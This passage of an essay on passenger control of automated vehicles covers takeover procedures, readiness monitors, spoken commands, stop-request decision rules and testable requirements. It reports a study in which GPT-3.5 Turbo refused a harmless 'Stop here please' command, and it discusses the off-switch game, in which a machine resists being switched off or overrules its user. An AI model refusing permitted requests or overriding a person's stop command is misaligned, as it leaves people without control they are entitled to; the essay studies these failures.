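Once the procedure starts, the user would have to be suitably engaged before control could transfer. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the proposals are stricter than the adopted text in requiring the user to have responded appropriately to the transfer, presumably with something like a small steering correction that fits the road. They are looser in that the user would no longer need to touch the steering wheel, only to be physically positioned to operate the controls. That wording suits someone who drives with adapted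 hand controls much better.

If she isn't suitably engaged when the time runs out, the ADS would have to end the procedure and bring the vehicle to a mitigated risk condition. If she requested the transfer herself, however, the ADS could keep driving. This exception is sensible because nothing is wrong with the car, and stopping on a motorway because she changed her mind would create a needless danger. In both cases the ADS would have to tell her promptly that the transfer had ended, and why.

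The proposals would also require the car to give a visual signal, together with a sound or vibration, throughout the transfer. If the system started the transfer and the user was slow to re-engage, the warning would have to become stronger or more frequent. It would ease off once she was re-engaging with enough time left. The manufacturer could leave out this escalation if the user had requested the transfer, since she would already expect to drive.

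An early notice to get ready would not count as the start of the procedure. For example, a car travelling at 100 km/h could tell her one kilometre, or 36 seconds, before the end of its domain that she will soon be driving. If that notice started the procedure, it would also start the warnings and suspend her film, and designers would be tempted to give shorter notice. The suspension would apply only to activities that the vehicle provides and permits because the ADS is driving. Music and navigation, which drivers may use anyway, would continue.

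#### Sharing the steering during the transfer

The sponsors want the ADS to reduce its control gradually as the user takes over. A simple way to describe this is as a weighted average:

steering angle = (1 − k) × angle chosen by the ADS + k × angle chosen by the person

At the start, k is 0 and the ADS steers alone. At the end, k is 1 and the person steers alone. Engineers call an immediate jump from 0 to 1 traded control. In haptic shared control, the person and the software both act on the same steering wheel, so the person can feel which way the software is steering and can push against it.

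Gradual transfer prevents a sudden swerve when a nervous passenger grips the wheel too hard. But averaging the two steering inputs can produce a worse result than either one alone. Suppose there is a mattress in the lane. The ADS steers 2 degrees left to avoid it, while the passenger steers 2 degrees right. Either choice would work, but halfway through the transfer, when k is 0.5, the average is zero and the car drives into the mattress. Feeling the software's push through the wheel might persuade the passenger to go left, but there is little time to react.

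The proposals deal with this by letting the ADS increase its control again, and even retake full control, if the vehicle isn't being driven safely. This protects the woman and the people in the next lane. But for a few seconds she is steering a car that may overrule her. If they crash then, investigators will want to know the value of k, which won't be in a log that records only the start and end of the procedure.

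#### What the readiness check protects and what it takes away

The check protects against handing a moving car to someone who can't drive it, such as a sleepy man who pulls the wheel because a dream startled him. It also protects people outside the car, who had no say. But it means that the ADS, not the user, makes the final decision about whether she is fit to drive, even though she may be trying to switch it off. If the ADS is interpreting the road incorrectly, the same fault, or another one, could also affect its assessment of her.

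A monitor that rarely makes mistakes can still refuse many capable people, because most people who ask to drive are awake and able. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests to drive come from unfit users. A monitor that catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly refuses 2 per cent of the rest would refuse 19 unfit users and about 20 fit ones, so more than half of its refusals would be mistakes. These figures are invented, but the calculation is a reason to ask manufacturers for both error rates. The monitor may also wrongly refuse the same people repeatedly, such as someone whose glasses interfere with the camera.

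The refusal is more tolerable if the person can still make the car stop. She then loses only the pleasure or convenience of driving, whereas if she can't stop the car either, she has no way out of a frightening ride. The right to a reason also seems too narrow. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, the proposals require an explanation when the ADS ends a transfer that has begun, but the summary mentions no such requirement when the ADS refuses to begin one. A message such as "Please fasten your seat belt" would let the person quickly fix the cause of some refusals.

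### How long people take

Researchers have measured takeover times mostly in driving simulators. The car drives itself while the participant reads or plays a game. The car then gives a warning, and the researchers time how long she takes to steer, brake or take hold of the wheel. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 such studies. The mean times averaged about 2.7 seconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 75 metres. People took longer if they had been holding a device or looking at another task. They were quicker in urgent situations, after practice, and when the warning used sound or vibration instead of only a light. When the mean time was longer, times also varied more from person to person.

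The meta-analysis is partly out of date, since it includes supervised systems as well as those that let people look away, and predates most of the level 3 cars on sale. Its average would also be a poor design target because drivers' times vary widely. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) describes an experiment in which 26 drivers took from about 2 to about 26 seconds to resume control when nothing was urgent. At 100 km/h, a car travels over 700 metres in 26 seconds. The slowest drivers would have exceeded the ten seconds that Regulation No. 157 guarantees, though a louder warning might have hurried them.

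Touching the wheel is also easier than understanding the traffic. The blog *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* warns that inattentive people supervising a car can take tens of seconds to regain awareness of the situation, while a safe drive can turn fatal in several seconds. A driver who brakes three seconds after the warning may have an excellent takeover time without knowing that a lorry is right behind her. Studies that stop timing at the driver's first movement therefore overstate how ready people are to take over.

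Recent work pays more attention to differences between people. In *It Matters Who Is Behind the Wheel*, Gonçalves, Pardo and colleagues (2025) analysed features from driver monitoring in partially automated driving and suggested that interfaces should adapt to a driver's profile, though they call their results preliminary. A private car could learn over months that its owner is slow to put down a book, and start its warnings earlier. A robotaxi would have no such data on a first-time passenger, so its warnings would have to start early enough for people who are slow to respond.

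### Why drivers take control back

*A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (2024), by Sina Nordhoff of Delft University of Technology, examines why people take over the driving. It draws on interviews with 103 users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, who were supervising the systems as drivers. They switched the systems off when they expected a failure, when the car behaved strangely, for instance by steering erratically, or when they thought the systems were unsuited to the weather or the road. They also did so out of frustration and distrust.

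Some drivers took over because they noticed that a passenger was uncomfortable, or that another road user was angry or embarrassed them. Passengers ordinarily influence a car in this way, as when one gasps and the driver slows down. A robotaxi has no driver to hear the gasp, so it can respond only if it has software that detects it. The interviews can't show how common each reason is, because the participants had chosen to use the systems and described their behaviour from memory. But they are good evidence that people want control for reasons other than avoiding a crash.

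The reasons for taking over probably apply to passengers more than the driving skills do. A passenger can find erratic steering just as frightening as a driver does, and may have even less idea what the car will do next. But she has no duty to watch for it, whereas a Tesla user who fails to intervene may be at fault, because the driver always remains responsible when using a supervised system under the UN rules on driver assistance, available on EUR-Lex.

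The measured times are best treated as a lower limit for passengers. Participants in these experiments are normally licensed drivers who sit at the wheel and know they may be asked to take over. A robotaxi passenger may be asleep in the back, unable to drive, or unfamiliar with the model, and she has not had the practice that shortened the times in the 2019 analysis. Sound and vibration should also work better than a light alone for passengers, since this depends on human senses and not on training, but a vibrating driver's seat won't wake someone in the back.

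Taking over a moving car is a poor emergency control for a passenger. Even a capable driver in the front seat would need several seconds to understand the situation, and she could usually get the car to stop sooner than that. Taking over makes more sense when the car has already stopped and needs to be moved, provided it has a steering wheel or another manual steering control.

### Vehicles without a wheel or pedals

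Some manufacturers leave out the steering wheel and pedals. This frees space, lets seats face each other, and removes a hard object that a passenger could hit in a crash. It also prevents several of the problems above, including toddlers grabbing the wheel, drunk passengers deciding to drive home, and confusion in the cabin about who is driving.

The main argument for keeping manual controls is that someone can drive the car when the ADS stops working. In Wuhan, a licensed passenger stranded in the middle lane of the ring road might have driven to the next exit in a minute or two, if the fault had left the steering and brakes usable. Manual controls would not have helped the cars with flat batteries in San Francisco. Police and firefighters may also need to move an empty car. Manual controls also let an owner drive outside the mapped area, which matters much more for a private car bought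 for holidays than for a city robotaxi.

The European Commission's regulation allows a fully automated vehicle to have a manual mode, limited to 6 km/h, for maintenance or for taking over after a minimal risk manoeuvre. The driver may stand outside and use a remote control if the vehicle is in direct sight and no more than 10 metres away. Unless it has failed, the automated driving system continues to detect obstacles and helps the driver stop before hitting one. A vehicle meant for manual driving at more than 6 km/h counts as a dual mode vehicle.

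At 6 km/h, a car covers 100 metres in a minute, which is fast enough to clear a junction or reach a nearby hard shoulder but slow enough for a beginner to stop within a metre or so. That speed is less suited to an elevated ring road with lorries on both sides, particularly for someone walking beside the car with a remote control. The rule describes how the mode must work but doesn't specify who may use it, so a company could reserve it for its own staff. A passenger would benefit only if the company gave her access and instructions, perhaps with an operator unlocking the mode after checking the cameras.

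Removing the controls also affects rules and tests designed for a driver who uses them. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one UN proposal on speed limiters includes dedicated ways to activate the device when testing vehicles without manual driving controls. Under the proposal, an adjustable speed limiter would also switch off when an ADS feature starts, so if a person takes back the driving in a car with pedals, the limit she set earlier may no longer apply.

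In the United States, one obstacle to cars without driving controls has been the federal brake standard, FMVSS No. 135, which called for a foot control for the service brakes. When Google asked about a car without pedals in 2016, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) accepted that the software could count as the driver for some purposes, but it would not interpret "foot control" to cover a car that had none. Google would need a rule change or an exemption. In 2022 NHTSA rewrote its crash protection standards to allow for vehicles without a driver's seat or steering wheel, but that rule did not deal with the brake pedal.

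In August 2025 NHTSA exempted Zoox's purpose-built vehicle, which has no steering wheel or pedals, so that the company could demonstrate it on public roads. The following month the agency announced plans to amend standards on gear selection, windscreen defrosting and wiping, and lighting for automated vehicles without manual controls, but the plans did not cover the brake pedal.

A foot brake is a poor control for passengers because it can be used only from one seat, and only by someone who can use their legs. If regulators remove the requirement for one, they could instead require something every passenger can use, such as a stop control within reach of each seat. Deleting the words "foot control" without adding such a requirement would remove the last brake a passenger could press.

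## Instructions about the trip, and when a vehicle should refuse them

A passenger in a car with no wheel or pedals can still tell it where to go and how to drive. The automated driving system (ADS) carries out the instructions, so the passenger needs no driving skill. The ADS can also check that an instruction is safe before acting on it, and can therefore refuse it. Few people would object if a car refused to run a red light, but a refusal to stop is much harder to justify because a passenger can't get out of a moving vehicle.

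### What a passenger can direct

The destination is the broadest choice a passenger makes, but the type of service often limits it. The European Commission's regulation covers passenger vehicles that serve either a predefined area or a "hub-to-hub" route with fixed start and end points.

The route is a smaller choice, but it can matter a lot to one person. Someone who panics in tunnels may prefer a bridge, even if it adds six minutes. Her request endangers nobody, and the company's likely objections are the cost, the battery and whether the bridge is within the vehicle's operational design domain. If it is, and the battery is sufficient, the company can agree and charge for the extra time.

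A passenger can also choose the stopping point, though the ADS may have to adjust it. If she picks a spot in a bus stop, the car might pull up 40 metres further on. The extra distance would matter to a passenger on crutches, so the car should show her the new place while she can still choose another.

Driving style includes how briskly the car accelerates, how hard it brakes, how fast it goes within the speed limit and how much room it leaves. Some of these choices affect only the people aboard. Reaching 50 km/h takes about 14 seconds at a gentle 1 m/s² and under six seconds at 2.5 m/s², but the car is moving throughout, so the gentle start adds only about four seconds to the trip. Over a trip with 20 such starts, a carsick passenger would lose less than a minute and a half. The gap to the car in front also affects other people. At 50 km/h, cutting it from two seconds to one shortens it from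 28 metres to 14, and the people in that car would bear part of the risk without having agreed to it.

### Spoken requests

Menus work well for destinations but less well for driving style. A passenger may say she gets carsick without naming a speed, a distance or a manoeuvre. Researchers have built several systems that use language models to turn such remarks into instructions for the car.

Some designs limit passengers to a few instructions. In *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), a language model converts whatever the passenger says into one of three instructions: drive faster, drive more carefully, or stop. It then restates the request and asks the passenger to confirm it before the car acts. Confirmation is sensible for "faster", since a misunderstanding could speed up a car whose passenger is already frightened, but it is a poor choice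 for an emergency stop because it adds delay.

Other designs let language influence the driving more directly. *Natural Language Instructions for Scene-Responsive Human-in-the-Loop Motion Planning in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a system that feeds passengers' instructions to the model that plans the car's path. The instructions measurably changed the path, but the results depended on how clearly people phrased them. Two passengers who want the same thing might get different driving because one phrases the instruction more clearly.

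#### A system that can refuse

*Jev with Foresight* (Qu, Chen and Labi, 2026) describes a system that makes refusal an explicit step. It uses Jev, a model that chooses among fixed answers and gives a probability for each instead of writing text. When a passenger speaks, Jev estimates whether the request asks the car to hit something, harm people or break a traffic law, and whether it is unrelated to driving. Jev also rates how aggressively the passenger wants the car to drive and identifies any requested manoeuvre, such as a stop or a lane change.

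The system refuses a request if the probability that it is unsafe is at least 0.8. Between 0.2 and 0.8, it holds the request until the passenger clarifies it. Below 0.2, it carries out the request unless the request is probably off topic.

Every half second, Jev then chooses whether the car should speed up, slow down, change lanes or carry on. Before each choice, a second model predicts how nearby vehicles would move over the next two seconds in response to each action, and ordinary code turns the predictions into warnings. For example, the code labels an action dangerous if it would leave less than 1.5 seconds before a collision.

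Qu and colleagues tested the first step on 138 commands in English and Chinese. Jev blocked all 23 unsafe commands and none of the 105 safe ones. It held about a third of the ten borderline commands. In the driving tests, it held a request to stay "glued to the bumper of the car ahead". The result for unsafe commands is good, but the set is small. If the 23 were a random sample, a system that misses 12 per cent of unsafe commands would have about a one in 20 chance of catching them all.

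In simulated motorway merging, the car did what the passenger wanted in 93 per cent of trials. The predictions reduced collisions from 26.0 to 2.4 per cent of runs. The remaining 12 collisions in 500 runs of at most ten seconds each are far too many for a real road, though merging is difficult and the researchers weren't presenting a finished product. No passenger took part, and the researchers gave the software the exact position of every vehicle, which real sensors can't provide.

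The results for stop requests are the most relevant to passenger control. With a simpler prediction method that assumed the car behind would keep its speed, slowing down often looked dangerous, and the car stopped in only 90 of 100 trials. With the better model, which predicted that the driver behind would brake, the car stopped in all 100. When Qu and colleagues made the simulated drivers more aggressive, fewer stop requests ended in a full stop, because stopping in front of a close follower looked dangerous again. A tailgater could therefore unknowingly prevent a car from stopping at its passenger's request.

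#### A system that refused to stop

Researchers from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover tested an open-source program called Talk2Drive in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026). Speech-recognition software transcribes a spoken request, a language model selects a driving script, and the car runs it. The researchers spoke 30 commands to the program with each of four language models.

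When someone said "Stop here please", three of the four models selected the stop script, but the oldest, GPT-3.5 Turbo, replied that it couldn't assist with that request. Developers train language models to decline harmful requests, and GPT-3.5 Turbo apparently applied that training to a harmless request that a car should always be able to handle.

Another failure occurred when someone asked the car to slow down and move to the right lane. In the run with Claude Opus 4.5, the speech recognition produced no text, but the program still selected a script for changing to the left lane. An empty transcript contains no instruction, so the vehicle needs to ask the speaker to repeat the request, as a person who heard nothing would.

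The models agreed with the program's own keyword rules in 57 to 70 per cent of cases. This doesn't measure accuracy, because the rules were sometimes strange and answered "Please speed up" with a lane change. The fastest model took 1.8 seconds on average from speech to action, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 25 metres. The slowest took 105 seconds in its worst case, or nearly 1.5 kilometres at that speed. Feakins and colleagues present these results as examples of what can go wrong, not as estimates of how often it does. Faster models would reduce the delay, but a single refusal to stop is enough to show that a passenger's spoken request to brake shouldn't depend solely on an ordinary language model. A simple detector for "stop" and a few similar words could run alongside it, with a physical button as a backup.

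### The law and the people outside

A passenger can't authorise an ADS to break traffic law. The European Commission requires the system to respect speed limits and comply with the traffic rules of the country where it operates. A passenger whose husband is having a heart attack may ask the car to speed. A human driver might agree and explain to the police later. An ADS that did so would need a way to distinguish her from a passenger who is late for a flight, and it would probably help her husband more by calling an ambulance and driving to meet it.

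Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor proposed a much more radical kind of instruction in *The Ethical Knob* (2017). The rider would turn a dial to set how much weight the car gives her life compared with the lives of people outside. The car would favour others at one end, treat everyone equally in the middle, and favour the rider at the other end. The rider would then make a moral choice that the manufacturer would otherwise make.

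To see what the dial does, let w be the weight of a life outside the car, with a life inside counting as 1. Suppose a collision is unavoidable. If the car continues straight ahead, it will kill a pedestrian with probability 0.4. If it swerves into a wall, it will kill the rider with probability 0.3. The car swerves if

0.4 × w > 0.3

or in other words if w is more than 0.75. A rider who sets w to 1 therefore accepts the wall. If she sets it to 0.5, the car heads for the pedestrian, even though that choice causes more deaths on average.

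European law forbids the second setting. Point 2.1.1.2 of Annex II to the European Commission's regulation prohibits a fully automated vehicle from ranking the protection of human life outside it below the protection of life inside it, so w can't be less than 1. Point 2.1.1.1 also forbids weighting by personal characteristics, so a rider couldn't tell the car to spare the young before the old. The Commission's March 2026 amendment left both points unchanged. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) gives manufacturers and authorities guidance on testing, but none on these two points.

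The rule prohibits only dial settings that value the rider's life above other people's. A rider could still ask the car to value other people's lives above her own, which is generous if she is alone. But if her daughter is in the next seat, that setting also reduces the daughter's protection. The simplest solution is to remove the dial and fix w at 1 for everyone.

A car often has to decide how much room to leave a cyclist, whereas it will rarely have to choose between two deaths. If a "faster" setting reduces that room from 1.5 metres to 1 metre, the passenger saves a few seconds and the cyclist bears the risk. Point 2.1.1.2 is in the part of the regulation on critical scenarios and may not apply to routine overtaking. But Annex II also requires the ADS to keep appropriate distances from other road users in normal traffic and to give the highest priority to protecting human life. Manufacturers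 should therefore exclude the cyclist's margin from the style settings. Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, argues that a vehicle can respond to human reasons only if its designers have ways to identify the relevant people and quantify their reasons. Unlike the passenger, the cyclist can't enter their reasons in an app.

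### Children, drunk riders and disagreements

Manufacturers have to plan for odd instructions. Under the regulatory text that Ciuffo and colleagues reproduce, those seeking EU approval must analyse occupants' mistakes, misunderstandings and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The European Commission also asks them to describe how the vehicle is protected against simple unauthorised operation.

If a nine-year-old riding to school alone tells the car to take him to a friend's house, the car should keep to the route his parents booked and, if he insists, connect him to an operator or a parent. Refusing does him little harm. If he asks to stop because he feels sick, the car should look for a safe place and alert an operator, since children do get sick in cars. A toddler may press a button just because of its colour, so the adults responsible for her need another way to protect her.

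A robotaxi can accept or refuse most instructions based on their effects, so it rarely needs to detect whether a passenger is drunk. If a drunk adult changes the destination from his home to another bar, the car can take him there, since the choice is unwise but lawful. If he asks it to go faster, it can do so within its normal limits. If he tells it to mount the pavement, it should refuse, as it would for a sober person. His condition matters more when he asks to get out beside fast traffic, and an operator may need to talk to him before he opens the door.

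When two riders disagree, whose request the vehicle follows should depend on the type of instruction. For the destination, the person who booked the trip is a reasonable default. For driving style, the vehicle should usually follow the gentler request, since a hurried rider loses a few minutes while a carsick one may suffer for the whole trip. Either rider should be able to stop the vehicle, because requiring both to agree would let an attacker keep a victim in the car. After one rider gets out, the other can continue and loses only a little time.

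The person who booked the trip may not be aboard, and paying for it shouldn't let them decide where another adult ends up. If a man books a ride for his former girlfriend and then changes the destination to his own address, the car should tell her about the change and let her stop or reject it.

Unlike the toddler, a rider who sees smoke may know about a hazard the car hasn't detected. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium notes that a vehicle with suitable cabin sensors might detect a hazard and start a stop by itself, but the sensors may miss a smouldering bag. The car should therefore treat a sensor alarm as evidence for her report, but should not dismiss the report just because there is no alarm.

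### Stopping now or a little later

Most stop requests leave the car a choice between stopping where it is and driving on to a better place. A simple rule for that choice compares the average harm of each option. Let p be the probability that the emergency is real, D the harm that a delay would cause in a real emergency, and S the added harm of stopping here instead of at the better place. If the car stops here, it incurs S whether or not the emergency is real. If it drives on, it incurs D only if the emergency is real, which comes to p × D on average. The car should therefore stop at once if

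p × D > S

Dividing both sides by D gives a threshold: the car should stop at once if p is greater than S ÷ D.

The table applies the rule to a quiet street and a motorway. The harms are in arbitrary points, and all the numbers are illustrative. They are based on the assumptions that one stop request in five is made in a real emergency and that the harm from a delay is proportional to its length.

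| | Quiet street, better place 30 seconds away | Motorway, hard shoulder 30 seconds away | Motorway, hard shoulder 75 seconds away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of delay in a real emergency (D) | 50 | 50 | 125 |
| Added harm of stopping here (S) | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Threshold (S ÷ D) | 2% | 40% | 16% |
| Average harm of delay when p is 20% | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| Decision | Stop now | Drive to the shoulder | Stop now |

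The answer for the quiet street hardly depends on the estimate of p. Even if only one request in 20 were genuine, the average harm of delay would be 2.5 points, still more than the 1 point for stopping. On the motorway, the answer depends on the distance to the shoulder and the evidence of an emergency. If a smoke alarm raised p to 95 per cent, the average harm of a 30-second delay would be 47.5 points, and the car should stop in its lane.

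Designers can easily read too much into a silent fire alarm. Suppose the alarm detects 90 per cent of fires and sounds falsely in 1 per cent of other cases. If every real emergency were a fire, a silent alarm would reduce p from 20 per cent to about 2.5 per cent. But if only a quarter of real emergencies are fires and the rest are events such as assaults and panic attacks, p falls only to about 16 per cent. With the shoulder 75 seconds away, 16 per cent is just over the threshold and 2.5 per cent is far below it, so a car whose designer considered only fires would drive past the point where a passenger under attack needed it to stop.

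S must include the harm to drivers behind, who may run into the stopped car, and their lives must count as much as the passenger's. The car can often reduce both harms by slowing down during the search, but the rule leaves out this option.

### The off-switch game

The rule assumes that the car takes a request seriously. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked why a machine would let a person switch it off if it could prevent this. A machine that is certain of its goal has a reason to resist, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

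"The Off-Switch Game" models a robot that is designed to do what is best for a human but is uncertain how good its planned action would be for her. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch it off. A perfectly rational human stops the robot only when the action would be bad for her. Waiting is therefore never worse on average than the other two options, and it is better when the robot is uncertain whether the action would be good or bad.

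Suppose the action is driving on down a crowded street. For the passenger, it is worth +10 with probability 0.7, because she gets home sooner, and −20 with probability 0.3, because the crowd turns out to be hostile. Stopping is worth 0. The average values are then:

driving on without asking = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1

deferring to a faultless passenger = 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Real passengers make mistakes. If she makes the wrong choice with probability e, she sometimes stops a good trip and sometimes lets a bad one continue:

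deferring to a fallible passenger = 7 × (1 − e) − 6 × e = 7 − 13e

Deferring is better than driving on when 7 − 13e is greater than 1, or when e is below 6/13 (about 0.46). In this example, the vehicle should still defer to a passenger who is wrong four times in ten, but not to one who chooses by tossing a coin, since deferring to her is worth only 0.5.

A passenger who fails to stop a bad trip leaves it no worse than if she had no off button, but one who presses the button for no reason can stop a good trip. Deferring to a passenger who sleeps through the trip is worth exactly as much as driving on, because she never stops the car. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the harmful case with a toddler alone in an automated car. The car should clearly drive her safely to preschool, and she is unlikely to understand any problem with its driving, so they argue that showing her a big red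 off switch would be irresponsible. They add that this argument clearly wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability.

Stopping carries no penalty in the game, whereas a stop in a motorway lane may cause a crash. If each stop loses 5 points, the value of deferring falls to 5.5 − 15e, and deferring is the better choice only while e is below 0.3. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that people mostly make mistakes when little is at stake, but a frightened passenger may make them mostly when a lot is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and mistakes, and describes the original assumptions as typically unrealistic.

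### When the software is wrong about the rider

How often a passenger can err before the car should ignore her depends on the car's own confidence. Suppose the car assigns a probability of 0.98, instead of 0.7, to the crowded street being fine. By its calculation, driving on is worth 9.4 and deferring to a passenger with error rate e is worth 9.8 − 10.2e, so it should ignore anyone who errs more than about 4 per cent of the time. It therefore ignores a passenger who errs 10 per cent of the time. But if the true probability is still 0.7, the car is overconfident and should have obeyed her, because obeying her would have been worth 5.7 and driving on is worth only 1.

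In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study obedience in robots that have to learn what a person wants from her orders. They define obedience as the probability that the robot follows an order, and compare this robot's results with those of one that always obeys. Whenever the person is not perfectly rational, a robot with a correct model of her can do better than one that always obeys, but only by sometimes disobeying her. They think a self-driving car should defer to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

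The advantage can disappear when the robot's model of the person is wrong. In simulations, Milli and colleagues left some of the things the person cared about out of the model. The robot then obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. When they added irrelevant factors instead, the robot became more obedient and still did better than one that always obeyed. If a car's model of its passenger includes only travel time, comfort and collision risk, it leaves out her fear of the man beside her. The car would then treat her request to stop as a mistake, because stopping makes the trip longer without reducing the risk of a collision.

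Milli and colleagues suggest a test for this problem. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether a model fitted to that order alone would have led it to do the same. A sound model would nearly always agree with the order, so frequent disagreement suggests that the model is missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. A robotaxi passenger may never give ten orders, but a company could apply the idea across its fleet by asking passengers why they stopped the car and comparing their answers with what the software had assumed.

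Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience. This is good advice for stop requests but worse advice for requests to go faster or pass closer, because their model includes only one human and one robot. It leaves out other people on the street, such as a cyclist whom the car could endanger by obeying its passenger.

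The strongest reason for doubt is that a right to stop may not be a right at all if software can overrule it. If the car decides whether the passenger is sober, sensible or in danger, she depends on the judgement of the system she is trying to stop. The European Commission requires a means for occupants to "request" a minimal risk manoeuvre, and that wording leaves some room to argue about whether the ADS may decline.

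Designers can reply that the software may influence where and when the car stops without deciding whether it stops. The time limit suggested earlier for finding a stopping place would ensure this. It might be 10 seconds on city streets and 60 seconds on motorways. Once it expires, the car ignores its estimate of p and stops in its lane unless braking at that moment would cause a collision. A ten-minute limit would defeat the purpose, so regulators would have to approve or set the limit.

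If the car also gives the reason for the delay, such as a lorry close behind, the passenger can wait or report something the car hasn't detected, such as a fire in the seat. The time limit still protects a passenger who can't speak freely.

The exception for collisions needs a limit too, or a persistent tailgater could keep the car moving indefinitely. The car can usually avoid being hit by slowing gradually. Stopping from 100 km/h at 1 m/s², a deceleration that the driver behind can easily match, would take 28 seconds and a little under 400 metres.

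## Writing control requirements that can be tested

A limit on how long a car may delay a stop protects the passenger only if someone can check that the car kept to it. A requirement that "the passenger keeps some control" is too vague to check, because a car with a working stop button meets it and so, arguably, does a car that only lets the passenger choose the music.

### The parts of a requirement

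A drafter has to settle seven points to turn the phrase into a requirement. The table shows one way to settle them for an emergency stop, using invented figures.

| Part | Possible answer for an emergency stop |
|---|---|
| Who may command | Any occupant |
| Input | A button within reach of every seat |
| Conditions | Whenever the ADS is driving, with or without a network connection |
| Response | The vehicle comes to a standstill in a permitted place and stays there |
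| Time | Within 30 seconds of the press |
| Exceptions | A hazard on a published list may delay the stop but not cancel it |
| What the rider is told | Within two seconds, that the car has registered the request and where it will stop |

If the drafter leaves out a detail, the manufacturer decides it. For example, the EU requires that occupants be able to request a stop, but it doesn't specify the time allowed or the exceptions.

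Road safety agents, as well as passengers, can give the vehicle orders. In April 2026 the United Kingdom proposed guidance on agents' instructions, which include pulling over, giving way and moving out of the way. According to GlobalAutoRegs, agents may give them by lights, sirens, audio messages or written signs. If an agent waves the car out of a fire engine's path just after the passenger has pressed the stop button, the car can't obey both at once. The drafter should give the agent's instruction priority, since clearing the way usually takes only seconds, and require the car to stop straight afterwards.

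The choice of verb also affects how a requirement is tested. The UN regulation on driver assistance, available on EUR-Lex, uses "shall" for duties that a system must always meet, including in every relevant test, and distinguishes these from duties that circumstances may prevent it from meeting. The EU's braking limit, for instance, is only an aim. If a car only has to "aim to stop" within 30 seconds and takes 38, an assessor still has to find out why it was late.

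### Design, performance and process rules

A design rule specifies what the manufacturer must build, such as a red button within 60 centimetres of every seat. An assessor can check it with a tape measure, and passengers find the same control in every make of car. But a car can comply even if its button takes two minutes to have any effect. Design rules also become outdated, as the American requirement for a foot brake did when companies began building cars without pedals.

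A performance rule specifies a result, such as stopping the car within 30 seconds of a request. The manufacturer can achieve it with a button, a voice command or a method not yet invented. The time limit is hard to choose because 30 seconds is generous on a quiet street but too short if the next lay-by is a minute away. An assessor can also test only a few of the situations the car will meet.

A process rule requires the manufacturer to argue that its system is safe and to show that it manages safety properly. The written argument, called a safety case, can cover emergencies that no test includes, such as an assault in the back seat. However, two manufacturers may persuade different authorities to accept different stopping times as safe, such as ten seconds and two minutes.

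The European Commission combines design, performance and process rules in one regulation. The regulation gives a standard emergency telephone symbol as an example of how to mark the operator call, which is close to a design rule, and caps acceleration for standing passengers, which is a performance rule. Its main process rule requires manufacturers to demonstrate "an acceptable degree of consideration" for safety during design and development. The stop request is closest to a design rule, because the vehicle must give passengers a way to request a stop but has no deadline for responding. Authorities may test any requirement in Annex II, so an assessor can press the button and time the stop, but the regulation gives no figure to compare the result with.

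The regulation suggests an indicative figure for overall safety of one death per ten million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour). That figure would not change if a passenger couldn't stop a circling car for an hour but got out unhurt. The regulation's definition of unreasonable risk is more useful, because it compares the vehicle with a manually driven one in a similar service. For a robotaxi, the comparison is presumably with a taxi, whose driver would pull over when asked. An assessor could therefore ask the manufacturer to show that passengers are no worse off without that driver.

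For automated valet parking, the European Commission leaves the pass and fail criteria to the approval authority. The parking feature must avoid all collisions with road users and obstacles in its path as it drives forward. This requirement is realistic in a car park at no more than 30 km/h, but much less so on a motorway.

The new UN rules rely mainly on process. The global technical regulation requires safety management, a safety case, monitoring, and validation by simulation, track tests and road tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, invited comments on the draft in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and their suppliers, supported adoption but objected to much of the approach. American law requires safety standards to be objective and measurable,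 because manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The alliance argued that process rules set no minimum level of safety and depend on the judgement of whoever applies them.

The alliance also objected, fairly, that the draft requires an ADS to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver" without defining how well such a driver performs. According to GlobalAutoRegs, draft guidance from July 2026 calls the careful driver a general concept and expects manufacturers to explain how they apply it. This turns an apparent performance rule into a process rule. But the alliance is inconsistent, because it would replace the draft's absolute ban on causing collisions with a standard of unreasonable risk, which is no easier to measure. Its members also have an obvious interest in rules that let them certify their own compliance.

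A mixture of styles would work best for a stop request. A passenger has to find the control quickly in a vehicle she may never have ridden in, so a design rule should fix its position and label. An assessor can time the car's response, so a performance rule suits that part. The safety case can then cover emergencies that nobody thought to list.

### A stop request in temporal logic

A performance rule written in ordinary English can still be ambiguous. For example, if a car must stop within 30 seconds of a request "unless there is a hazard", it is unclear whether a second request restarts the 30 seconds, or whether a hazard that passes after three seconds excuses the car for the rest of the trip.

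Temporal logic is a notation for what must hold over time. Amir Pnueli introduced it to computer science in 1977 as a way of reasoning about programs, and a later version, metric temporal logic, added time limits. In this notation, the rule "whenever a stop is requested and no listed hazard is present, the vehicle is at standstill within T seconds" becomes:

G ( (r ∧ ¬h) → F[0,T] s )

The letters and symbols have these meanings:

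- r is true at the moment the passenger requests a stop.
- h is true while a listed hazard is present.
- s is true while the vehicle is at a standstill.
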